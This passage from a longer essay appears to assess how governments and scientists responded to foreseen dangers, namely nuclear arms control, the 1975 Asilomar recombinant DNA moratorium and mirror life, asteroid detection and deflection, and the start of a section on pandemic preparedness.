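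These are good reasons for the United States to want a broader treaty, but weaker reasons to let the old limits expire before there is one. China says it will not join disarmament talks at this stage because the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. If they expand their arsenals instead, China will be even harder to persuade. Putin's offer did not restore inspections, which is the best objection to it, but rejecting the offer has not restored them either, and the United States could have withdrawn after a year.

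### Diplomacy since February 2026

NPT members review the treaty every five years, and their conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the five official nuclear powers working together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The deleted passages included a call for a successor to New START, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

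The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains legally binding even when its members fail to agree on a review. The failure matters because countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for a commitment from the treaty's nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament, and those members are not visibly keeping that commitment.

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Kimball calls the declaration "woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False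 Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

### Management, deterrence or luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is one of the best examples of people acting on a foreseen threat if governments managed the danger well, but a poor guide to the next threat if they were lucky. Two incidents show why it is hard to tell whether it was good management or luck.

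On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board the submarine, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. The CTBTO's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and nuclear testing* credits Arkhipov with vetoing the launch, though witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

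On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new warning system. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Russian government said in 2006 that its commanders would never have launched based on a warning from only one system. Petrov thought that a colleague with purely military training would have reported an attack.

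Dean Acheson, who had overseen the first American plan for controlling atomic energy and later advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed the crisis's peaceful end to "plain dumb luck". The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argued in 2017 that governments and scholars overestimate how much control leaders had, because they treat every disaster that did not happen as proof that the safeguards worked. By contrast, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known incidents the same year and concluded that most were less dangerous than people claim, and that caution and good procedures had stopped them from getting worse.

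Much of this dispute depends on how to classify people like Petrov. Tertrais can count him as part of the system, since the Soviet military assigned a person to judge the computer's warnings. Pelopidas can answer that nobody designed the system so that this particular man would be on duty. Both descriptions are accurate, and a safeguard that works only when the right person is on shift depends partly on luck.

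Eighty years without nuclear war is evidence against a very high annual risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is small or moderate. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). At 0.1% a year the chance would be 92%, and at 3% about 9%.

Deterrence is a good explanation of why leaders have not deliberately started a nuclear war, since they expected to lose their own countries. It does not explain why no false alarm or frightened captain started one by accident, and it may make accidents more dangerous by keeping weapons ready to fire. About 2,100 are on high alert today. Agreements between the American and Soviet governments helped reduce the risk of accidents. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, and the INF Treaty later removed missiles that could have hit Soviet targets within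 about ten minutes, which left more time to recognise a mistake. But the link came too late for Arkhipov and played no part in Petrov's decision, and the treaty came after both, so luck must also have helped prevent an accidental war.

### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** Scientists warned publicly of a nuclear arms race in August 1945. The danger from fallout became widely known in 1954.
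2. **When was the first binding action?** The Partial Test Ban of 1963 was the first treaty to restrain the American and Soviet competition, 18 years after the warning. The first limits on their arsenals followed in 1972.
3. **Was harm visible by then?** Fallout was already contaminating people, so the test ban was a reaction to it. Measures against nuclear war itself have been preventive, though the two governments agreed on little until Cuba had frightened them.
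4. **Was the action enough?** It was for fallout. It has also kept the number of nuclear-armed countries well below Kennedy's forecast. Nobody can say the same about nuclear war, because thousands of warheads remain and the absence of a war so far may owe a good deal to luck.
5. **Did it last?** The two treaties of the 1960s have lasted, though the NPT is under strain. Every treaty limit on American and Russian long-range weapons has ended, and the two countries are not negotiating new ones.

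## The 1975 Asilomar conference and scientists' pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The technique had harmed nobody and the biologists could not compel anyone to comply, but researchers stopped the experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules for resuming them. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that people often cite the meeting as proof that science can regulate itself.

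### How biologists splice genes, and what they feared

Some enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. In 1972 Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis of Stanford University found that one such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA it has cut will join when mixed, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium. A second enzyme seals the join. To copy a foreign gene, a researcher splices it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides.

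Recombinant DNA experiments usually used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria there. Biologists worried that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory in someone's intestines and spread a toxin, antibiotic resistance, or genes from a tumour-causing virus.

Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, had planned the sort of experiment that caused this alarm. He was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Mertz was going to put its genes into *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after asking other scientists he could not rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

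Infection was a plausible danger. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures by mouth into cotton-plugged glass tubes. When Berg tested his staff, all had antibodies to SV40, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. None had fallen ill. SV40 had also contaminated early polio vaccines, and nobody had found extra cancers among the several million people who received them.

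### From a vote in New Hampshire to a worldwide halt

Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) spliced together plasmids carrying resistance to two antibiotics and got *E. coli* to copy the result. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their request, which appeared in *Science* in September.

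The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. By then other scientists were writing to ask for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time's *Doomsday*. His committee met for one day in April 1974 and decided to ask everyone to stop.

Their letter came out in July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

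- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses

The letter's signers asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research.

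### How the rules matched containment to risk

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting on 24 February 1975 by telling the audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They struggled to agree for two days. One panel proposed an elaborate ranking of experiments. A British specialist in gut infections asked which of the panel's members had handled a germ that could cause an epidemic, and almost none had. James Watson, who seven months earlier had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted to end it without adopting the panel's restrictions.

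Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, helped break the deadlock by promoting the idea of building bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which would let more experiments go ahead. A panel of lawyers also helped on the third evening, when they described what a court might do to a scientist whose organism escaped and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote their statement through the night, and only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed it at the final vote the next day.

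The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk, and called for scientists to revise them as they learned more. Copying harmless DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Scientists were still to defer work with toxin genes or genes from highly dangerous germs, and with cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

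NIH adopted the conference's provisional statement the day after the meeting, as interim rules for laboratories with federal money, and issued full guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each experiment a physical level and a biological one, which National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
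| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure below that outside, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 so weakened that about one cell in 100 million survives outside |
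| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

The two kinds of barrier were meant to back each other up. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about ten cells would survive a one-millilitre spill of an EK2 strain, and about 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill. Weakened bacteria made small accidents much safer, but large batches still needed good walls and filters.

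### How NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines started strict and became looser as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Biologists also discovered that stretches of extra DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit these out, so they usually cannot make a working protein from a natural animal gene.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the changes that followed. NIH eased the rules in December 1978 and added a public procedure for amending them. In 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12, which about 80% of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted most of these experiments from the rules. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. NIH's advisory committee rejected the proposal, and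 the 1982 version was still mandatory for every institution that received NIH funding.

The NIH guidelines never became law. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, including one for a total moratorium, but none reached a floor vote. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply.

### How good a model is Asilomar?

The strongest point in the moratorium's favour is that it held. Berg, its main organiser, writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine agrees, although many scientists had protested. By contrast, Szilard's 1939 pact among physicists collapsed as soon as one group in Paris refused to join. The biologists also acted on a hypothesis, before anyone had been hurt, as the claim about human foresight predicts.

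But the biologists had an easier task than the physicists. The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment for seven months, and everyone knew when the meeting to review it would take place. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on NIH funding, so a researcher who cheated risked losing grants and reputation. Few people had money at stake yet. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later disputes, such as the one over stem cells, because economic interests and moral disagreements are already entrenched in them.

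Scientists who held back could lose credit for a discovery. Mertz was able to make the hybrid molecules in 1972 and might have been the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. Cohen and Boyer, who worked with plasmids rather than tumour viruses, went ahead and became the legal inventors of the technique.

The hazard also proved far smaller than the biologists had feared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health. Fredrickson argues that nobody should use this hindsight to judge the people at Asilomar, who had to decide without it. He is right that the safety record doesn't make their caution foolish, but it does limit what the episode can prove, because the rules never had to contain a truly dangerous organism.

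#### Patents and the race for insulin

Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Both had signed the July letter. The application did not break the moratorium, which restricted experiments, not patents, and the university's licensing office argued that a patent could help prevent misuse. Berg knew about the application before the conference and reportedly feared that publicity would distract people from safety. Most participants seem not to have heard about it.

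The rules soon came under commercial pressure. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, researchers at UCSF used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the bacteria they had made and destroyed them only later. An observer of Boyer's laboratory during that period wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

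The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene, so Genentech's scientists built an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not cover. This avoided regulation, as Yi says, but it also removed much of the danger, because a gene assembled from scratch cannot bring along an unknown virus. The rules did some good here by making the safer method quicker.

#### What the organisers left out

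Baltimore announced at the start that the meeting would not discuss weapons or altering human genes. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control research, but did not. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

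Berg defends the omissions by arguing that human genetic engineering was still far off and that three days were barely enough to deal with laboratory safety. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, thinks the omissions were political. In her view, the organisers had already settled on voluntary rules from NIH and needed to keep larger questions out of the discussion. She is right about the order of events, since the July letter had already asked NIH for guidelines. But the narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible. The participants nearly failed to agree even on safety, where they had shared facts and a shared interest in going back to work.

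### The secret Soviet weapons programme

Berg's defence is weaker for weapons, which were not far off. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Britain's draft had provided for inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them. The convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar.

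The Soviet programme became by far the largest of its kind in history and lasted at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet molecular biologists had a strong reason to take part, because weapons work brought them money to catch up with the West after decades of government hostility to genetics. Fredrickson lists five Soviet scientists among those at Asilomar, and South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that three hid their links to the programme. At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

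Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped any of this, since the Biological Weapons Convention had not. The Asilomar rules worked on people who wanted to avoid accidents and who published their results, which let colleagues see what they were doing, but the rules could not restrain a government that was deliberately developing a hazard in secret. Yet in June 1982, NIH's advisers voted against adding a ban on biological weapons to the guidelines because they thought the convention already covered it.

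### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, fifty years after the Berg letter, an international group of scientists, including two Nobel laureates, issued a similar warning. In an article in *Science* and a long technical report, they urged that nobody create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms.

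They reasoned that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and have few natural enemies to keep its numbers down. It might starve, because most nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some have no handedness and might sustain it. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape "could be devastating for the entire world".

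Nobody can make such an organism yet. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some scientists thought it was more than ten years away, even with heavy investment. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published when the warning came out, put it decades away at the current pace, unless AI or another technology sped up the research. Berg's committee had less time, because in 1974 other laboratories were about to start the experiments it feared.

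The danger of mirror life had been in print for 32 years before experts examined it thoroughly for the 2024 warning. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* which said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone hoping to make it should consider this before starting. *Wired* raised the same worry in 2010. Some researchers nevertheless began working towards mirror cells, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two related grants worth nearly $4 million, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*.

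The people closest to the work on mirror life changed their minds quickly. Several of the scientists who wrote the warning had been trying to create mirror life themselves. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they believe nobody is now actively pursuing mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not pay for it. More than 150 experts discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and meetings in Manchester and Washington followed that September.

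Scientists have found it harder to agree on where to stop. Mirror molecules already exist and may make useful drugs, because the body is slow to break them down. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) distinguishes them from self-sufficient mirror cells, which do not exist, but each advance with the molecules could bring the cells a little closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* about which research to restrict. In a survey reported in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 27% of professionals who might conduct or regulate this work wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% did not, and 42% were unsure, but 80% said governments should already be considering the matter.

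The restraint so far has been voluntary, and a funder's refusal stops only researchers who need that funder's money. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has called for laws against creating mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now because both take so long, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Like recombinant DNA, mirror life can be given up with little loss, since few people work on it and nobody sells it, and this makes it a favourable test of foresight. Restraint will get harder if the technical barriers fall while the rules are still voluntary.

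### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** Singer and Söll's letter appeared in September 1973. Pollack had warned Berg privately two years earlier.
2. **When was the first binding action?** NIH imposed its interim rules in February 1975, 17 months after the published warning, and its full guidelines in 1976. They bound only researchers with federal money, and Congress never passed a law.
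3. **Was harm visible by then?** No. The moratorium and the rules were both preventive.
4. **Was the action enough?** It was more than enough for the accidents people feared, because the hazard turned out to be slight. Nobody knows whether it would have contained a serious one. It did nothing about weapons.
5. **Did it last?** The moratorium lasted seven months and ended as planned. NIH relaxed the rules because the evidence had changed, and American laboratories still follow protocols that descend from them.

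## The search for dangerous asteroids, from Spaceguard to NEO Surveyor

Because nobody causes asteroid impacts, a government can try to prevent them without restricting what anyone does. It has to pay for telescopes to search for objects whose orbits bring them near the Earth, and deflect any that are going to hit. Astronomers, mostly with American money, have now found nearly all the asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation. They have found fewer than half of those big enough to devastate a region, although Congress told NASA, the US space agency, to find 90% of them by 2020.

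### What an impact would do

The US National Research Council published these rough averages in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010):

| Diameter | Average gap between impacts | Energy, in tons of TNT | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 200 years | 1 million | Explosion in the air |
| 50 m | 2,000 years | 10 million | Local destruction |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | 300 million | Regional destruction |
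| 1 km | 700,000 years | 100 billion | Possible global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 100 trillion | Mass extinction |

On these figures, the chance of an impact in any given century is about 1 in 300 for a 140-metre asteroid and 1 in 7,000 for a kilometre-sized one.

Even small asteroids can hurt people. On 15 February 2013 an undetected 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general. The audit also describes 2020 LD, an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide that astronomers discovered only after it had passed Earth, inside the Moon's orbit, in June 2020. If it had hit, it would have dug a crater 3.5 kilometres across and levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres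 away.

The impact of an asteroid about a kilometre or more across would send dust and soot into the stratosphere and dim the sun. Harvests would fail around the world, and most of the victims would die of starvation rather than from the blast.

### From the dinosaurs to the first order from Congress

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported in *Science* that clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to stop plants from growing. Many geologists doubted this until researchers identified a crater of the right age and size in Mexico in 1991.

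By then Congress had asked NASA how to find such objects. A committee led by the astronomer David Morrison responded with *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), named after a warning system in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. It proposed six new telescopes around the world, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The committee expected them to find at least 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within 25 years, but NASA did not build them.

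In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The impacts were a harmless warning, and people around the world were watching because astronomers had predicted them. That same week, the House science committee voted to have NASA plan a catalogue of large near-Earth objects. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) dates the resulting order to 1995, but the usual date is 1998, when NASA accepted the goal of finding 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years.

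NASA met that goal slightly late and very cheaply. Its most productive search in the early years used telescopes and detectors that the US Air Force had developed to track satellites. In 2011 a team led by the astronomer Amy Mainzer estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, of which astronomers had found 911, or 93%. None of those 911 was on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

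### What the search was worth

The 1992 committee thought that an object large enough for a global catastrophe arrived about once in 500,000 years and might kill a quarter of humanity, then about 1.4 billion people. The expected loss is the annual probability multiplied by the deaths:

(1 / 500,000) × 1.4 billion ≈ 2,800 deaths a year

Asteroids kill no one in almost every year, but a government should compare its yearly spending with the average number of deaths. The committee's plan would have cost about $12 million a year over 25 years, or about $4,300 for each expected death. NASA was actually spending roughly $1 million a year, or about $360 for each expected death. American regulators now commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

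The estimate that such an impact would kill a quarter of humanity was an educated guess, since nobody has seen one. But the search would have been worth the money even if the estimate was a hundred times too high. It could save lives only in the unlikely case that an asteroid was coming and people managed to deflect it or prepare for it; otherwise it would provide reassurance.

The remaining danger is much smaller. In 2010 the National Research Council put the long-run average for asteroids of all sizes at 91 deaths a year. NASA's new asteroid telescope alone received $300 million in 2026, about $3.3 million for each death in that annual average. That spending is still defensible, though no longer exceptionally good value.

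### An order without the money

In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. There are roughly 25,000 of these, and many are as dark as coal. According to the National Research Council's 2010 report, the administration had not requested new money for the task and Congress had not provided any.

Astronomers had found 24% of the 140-metre objects by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to NASA OIG. At that rate, about two percentage points a year, they would reach 90% in another 23 years. NASA has said it would take at least 30 years with existing telescopes, presumably because astronomers have already catalogued the objects that are easiest to find.

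NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search in the 2000s. Its budget for near-Earth objects rose to about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. The first increase came when President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, before the Chelyabinsk explosion that people often credit for the growth. The explosion probably helped with the second increase. The basic search programme received $41 million in 2025, hardly more than in 2014 even before adjusting for inflation. Most of the budget's growth since 2014 has gone to two spacecraft, one to test deflection and one to search.

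### NEO Surveyor's long wait

NEO Surveyor is a telescope meant to complete the search for dangerous asteroids. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones as well as bright ones. Heat also indicates an asteroid's size better than visible light, in which a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. From space, the telescope can search closer to the direction of the Sun than telescopes on the ground, which are limited by glare.

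Mainzer's team first proposed the concept in 2005, according to *NEO Surveyor is confirmed* (Dreier, 2022). The team entered it in NASA's competition for smaller planetary missions in 2006, 2010 and 2015. It never won, though NASA paid for some development work. The competition rewards scientific discovery, and a survey of hazards seems less exciting than a visit to an unexplored world. NASA OIG found the same problem across the agency, where planetary defence was at a disadvantage in competing with exploration for money because its purpose was practical.

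NASA agreed in 2019 to build the telescope outside the competition, but the delays continued. In December 2020 it postponed a decision that would have let the team move on to detailed design. Dreier (2020) complained in *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* that the project had by then spent more than five years in its first phase. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for the telescope, but NASA's auditors give much the same account.

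The worst cut came in the request for fiscal 2023. NASA had projected that the telescope would need $174.2 million that year. The agency asked Congress for $39.9 million, SpaceNews reported, and received $90 million. That was too little to keep the launch from slipping from 2026 to 2028. In *Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Clears NASA Review, But Two-Year Delay Hikes Cost* (2022), Mainzer said NASA had slowed the project to cover overruns on other missions. According to Dreier, the team also had to lay off engineers and scientists and buy key parts later, when inflation was high.

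Between May 2021 and November 2022, the estimated cost of developing the telescope more than doubled, from $640 million to $1.36 billion. The estimate for the whole mission, including operations, rose from $896–991 million to about $1.6 billion. Both increases were far larger than the $84 million withheld in one year. Delay may not account for all of the growth, because the 2021 figures were preliminary and NASA said the later ones allowed for technical risks and uncertain budgets.

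The project has gone better since. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date of September 2027 at the earliest, ahead of the official deadline of June 2028. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in July 2026 that the project was within its budget but had little in reserve. Detector faults and trouble with a new test chamber had used up some of the spare time in its schedule. The team had also found that it might need three observations of an object, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough.

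Congress has become more generous than the White House. It provided $300 million for fiscal 2026, when the administration had asked for $266.3 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For 2027, a House committee approved at least $283.7 million, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate's version came out only on 12 November (Marcia Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*), and the two chambers have not yet agreed. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December.

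Mainzer expects the telescope to reach the 90% target within 10 to 12 years of starting work. If it launches on time, it would reach the target between 2037 and 2039, nearly two decades after the deadline.

### Moving an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a half-ton spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, at roughly 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos was no threat, but NASA chose it because it circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could time its orbit before and after the crash. The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and NASA had set the minimum for success at a change of 73 seconds. Cristina Thomas and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the crash shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, give or take one minute.

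The crash worked so well partly because debris flew off the surface and pushed the asteroid the other way, like rocket exhaust. Andrew Cheng and colleagues calculated that Dimorphos received about 3.6 times the momentum that the spacecraft alone would have given it. The multiplier depends on what an asteroid is made of, so engineers cannot assume it would be the same for another asteroid.

The change in speed was only about 2.7 millimetres a second, so an asteroid that was heading for the Earth would need time to drift clear. As a rule of thumb, a push along the orbit shifts an asteroid's later position by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time:

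3 × 0.0027 m/s × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 256 km a year

At that rate, an asteroid would take about 25 years to shift by the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. A heavier spacecraft, or several, would shorten that time. Deflection still depends on finding the asteroid early, and a late discovery could leave evacuation as the only defence.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

The warning system had its first real use soon afterwards. On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the probability of impact passed 1%, the level at which NASA has to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies about any object wider than 10 metres. NASA had no official procedure for doing this in 2014. An international network of astronomers also alerted the UN, which passes such warnings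 to its members.

The probability of impact rose to about 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to almost nothing within a week. This pattern is normal, because early observations allow a wide range of possible paths, and the Earth covers only a small part of that range. As astronomers narrow the range, the Earth fills a larger share of it, so the probability rises until new observations put the Earth outside the range. People who saw the probability rising could easily have concluded that the danger was growing.

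Officials handled the episode well. They published each change in the odds of an impact, followed their own rules and had an answer within two months. But the telescope spotted 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach, so there would have been no warning if the asteroid had hit Earth on that pass.

### Easy politics, up to a point

Nobody makes money from asteroid impacts, so no industry has funded a campaign to deny the threat. Governments also do not have to trust one another, because a country that searches the sky loses nothing if its rivals do not. One rich country can pay for the whole search, so the collective action problem hardly arises. Under the 1992 committee's assumptions, impacts would kill about 130 Americans a year on average, so the proposed telescopes would have cost the United States less than $100,000 for each expected American death.

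The search for dangerous asteroids easily won broad support, but that support didn't bring much money. In a 2023 poll, 60% of Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA. Members of both parties praised planetary defence at a House hearing in May 2025, when NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. Even an unopposed cause can lose out to projects whose supporters care more about them, as the asteroid search repeatedly did.

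Deflection would be harder to agree on. Pushing an asteroid moves its predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface before moving it off the Earth entirely, so a push that fell short could shift the impact from one country to another. If there were little warning, the most powerful tool would be a nuclear explosion, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids in space. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Space agencies rehearse such decisions in exercises, but no government has had to make one.

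### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** The Alvarez paper of 1980 showed what an impact could do. The Spaceguard report of 1992 set out the present danger in detail and proposed a remedy.
2. **When was the first binding action?** Congress and NASA settled on the first search target in 1998, 18 years after the Alvarez paper. The 2005 target is a matter of law. Both bind only NASA, and neither came with enough money.
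3. **Was harm visible by then?** Only on Jupiter. The search has been preventive throughout.
4. **Was the action enough?** It was for kilometre-sized asteroids, which were most of the danger. It has not been for 140-metre ones, and a single test on a harmless asteroid is a good start on deflection but not yet a defence.
5. **Did it last?** The results last unusually well, because astronomers can predict most of the orbits they have measured for a century or so. The funding is less secure. NASA (2025) planned to cut planetary defence from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Most of that drop reflects the end of work on building NEO Surveyor, but NASA OIG warns that the budget leaves no room for another mission after it.

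## Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, and the response when it came

Governments have had far more practice with epidemics than with asteroids. Between 2003 and 2019 they dealt with SARS, a new influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika, and they ran exercises simulating pandemics that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Experts had just ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, yet when COVID-19 arrived, both were among the rich countries that did worst. People then did several things few planners had thought possible, such as making a vaccine within a year. The preparation and the response should therefore be judged separately.

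### Warnings from 2003 to 2019

In 2003 a new coronavirus spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries. The disease it caused, SARS, killed 774 of about 8,100 known patients. Doctors ended the outbreak within months, partly because patients rarely infected anyone before they were obviously ill. In 2007 four microbiologists in Hong Kong warned that the many similar viruses in bats, combined with the habit of eating wild mammals, were "a time bomb".

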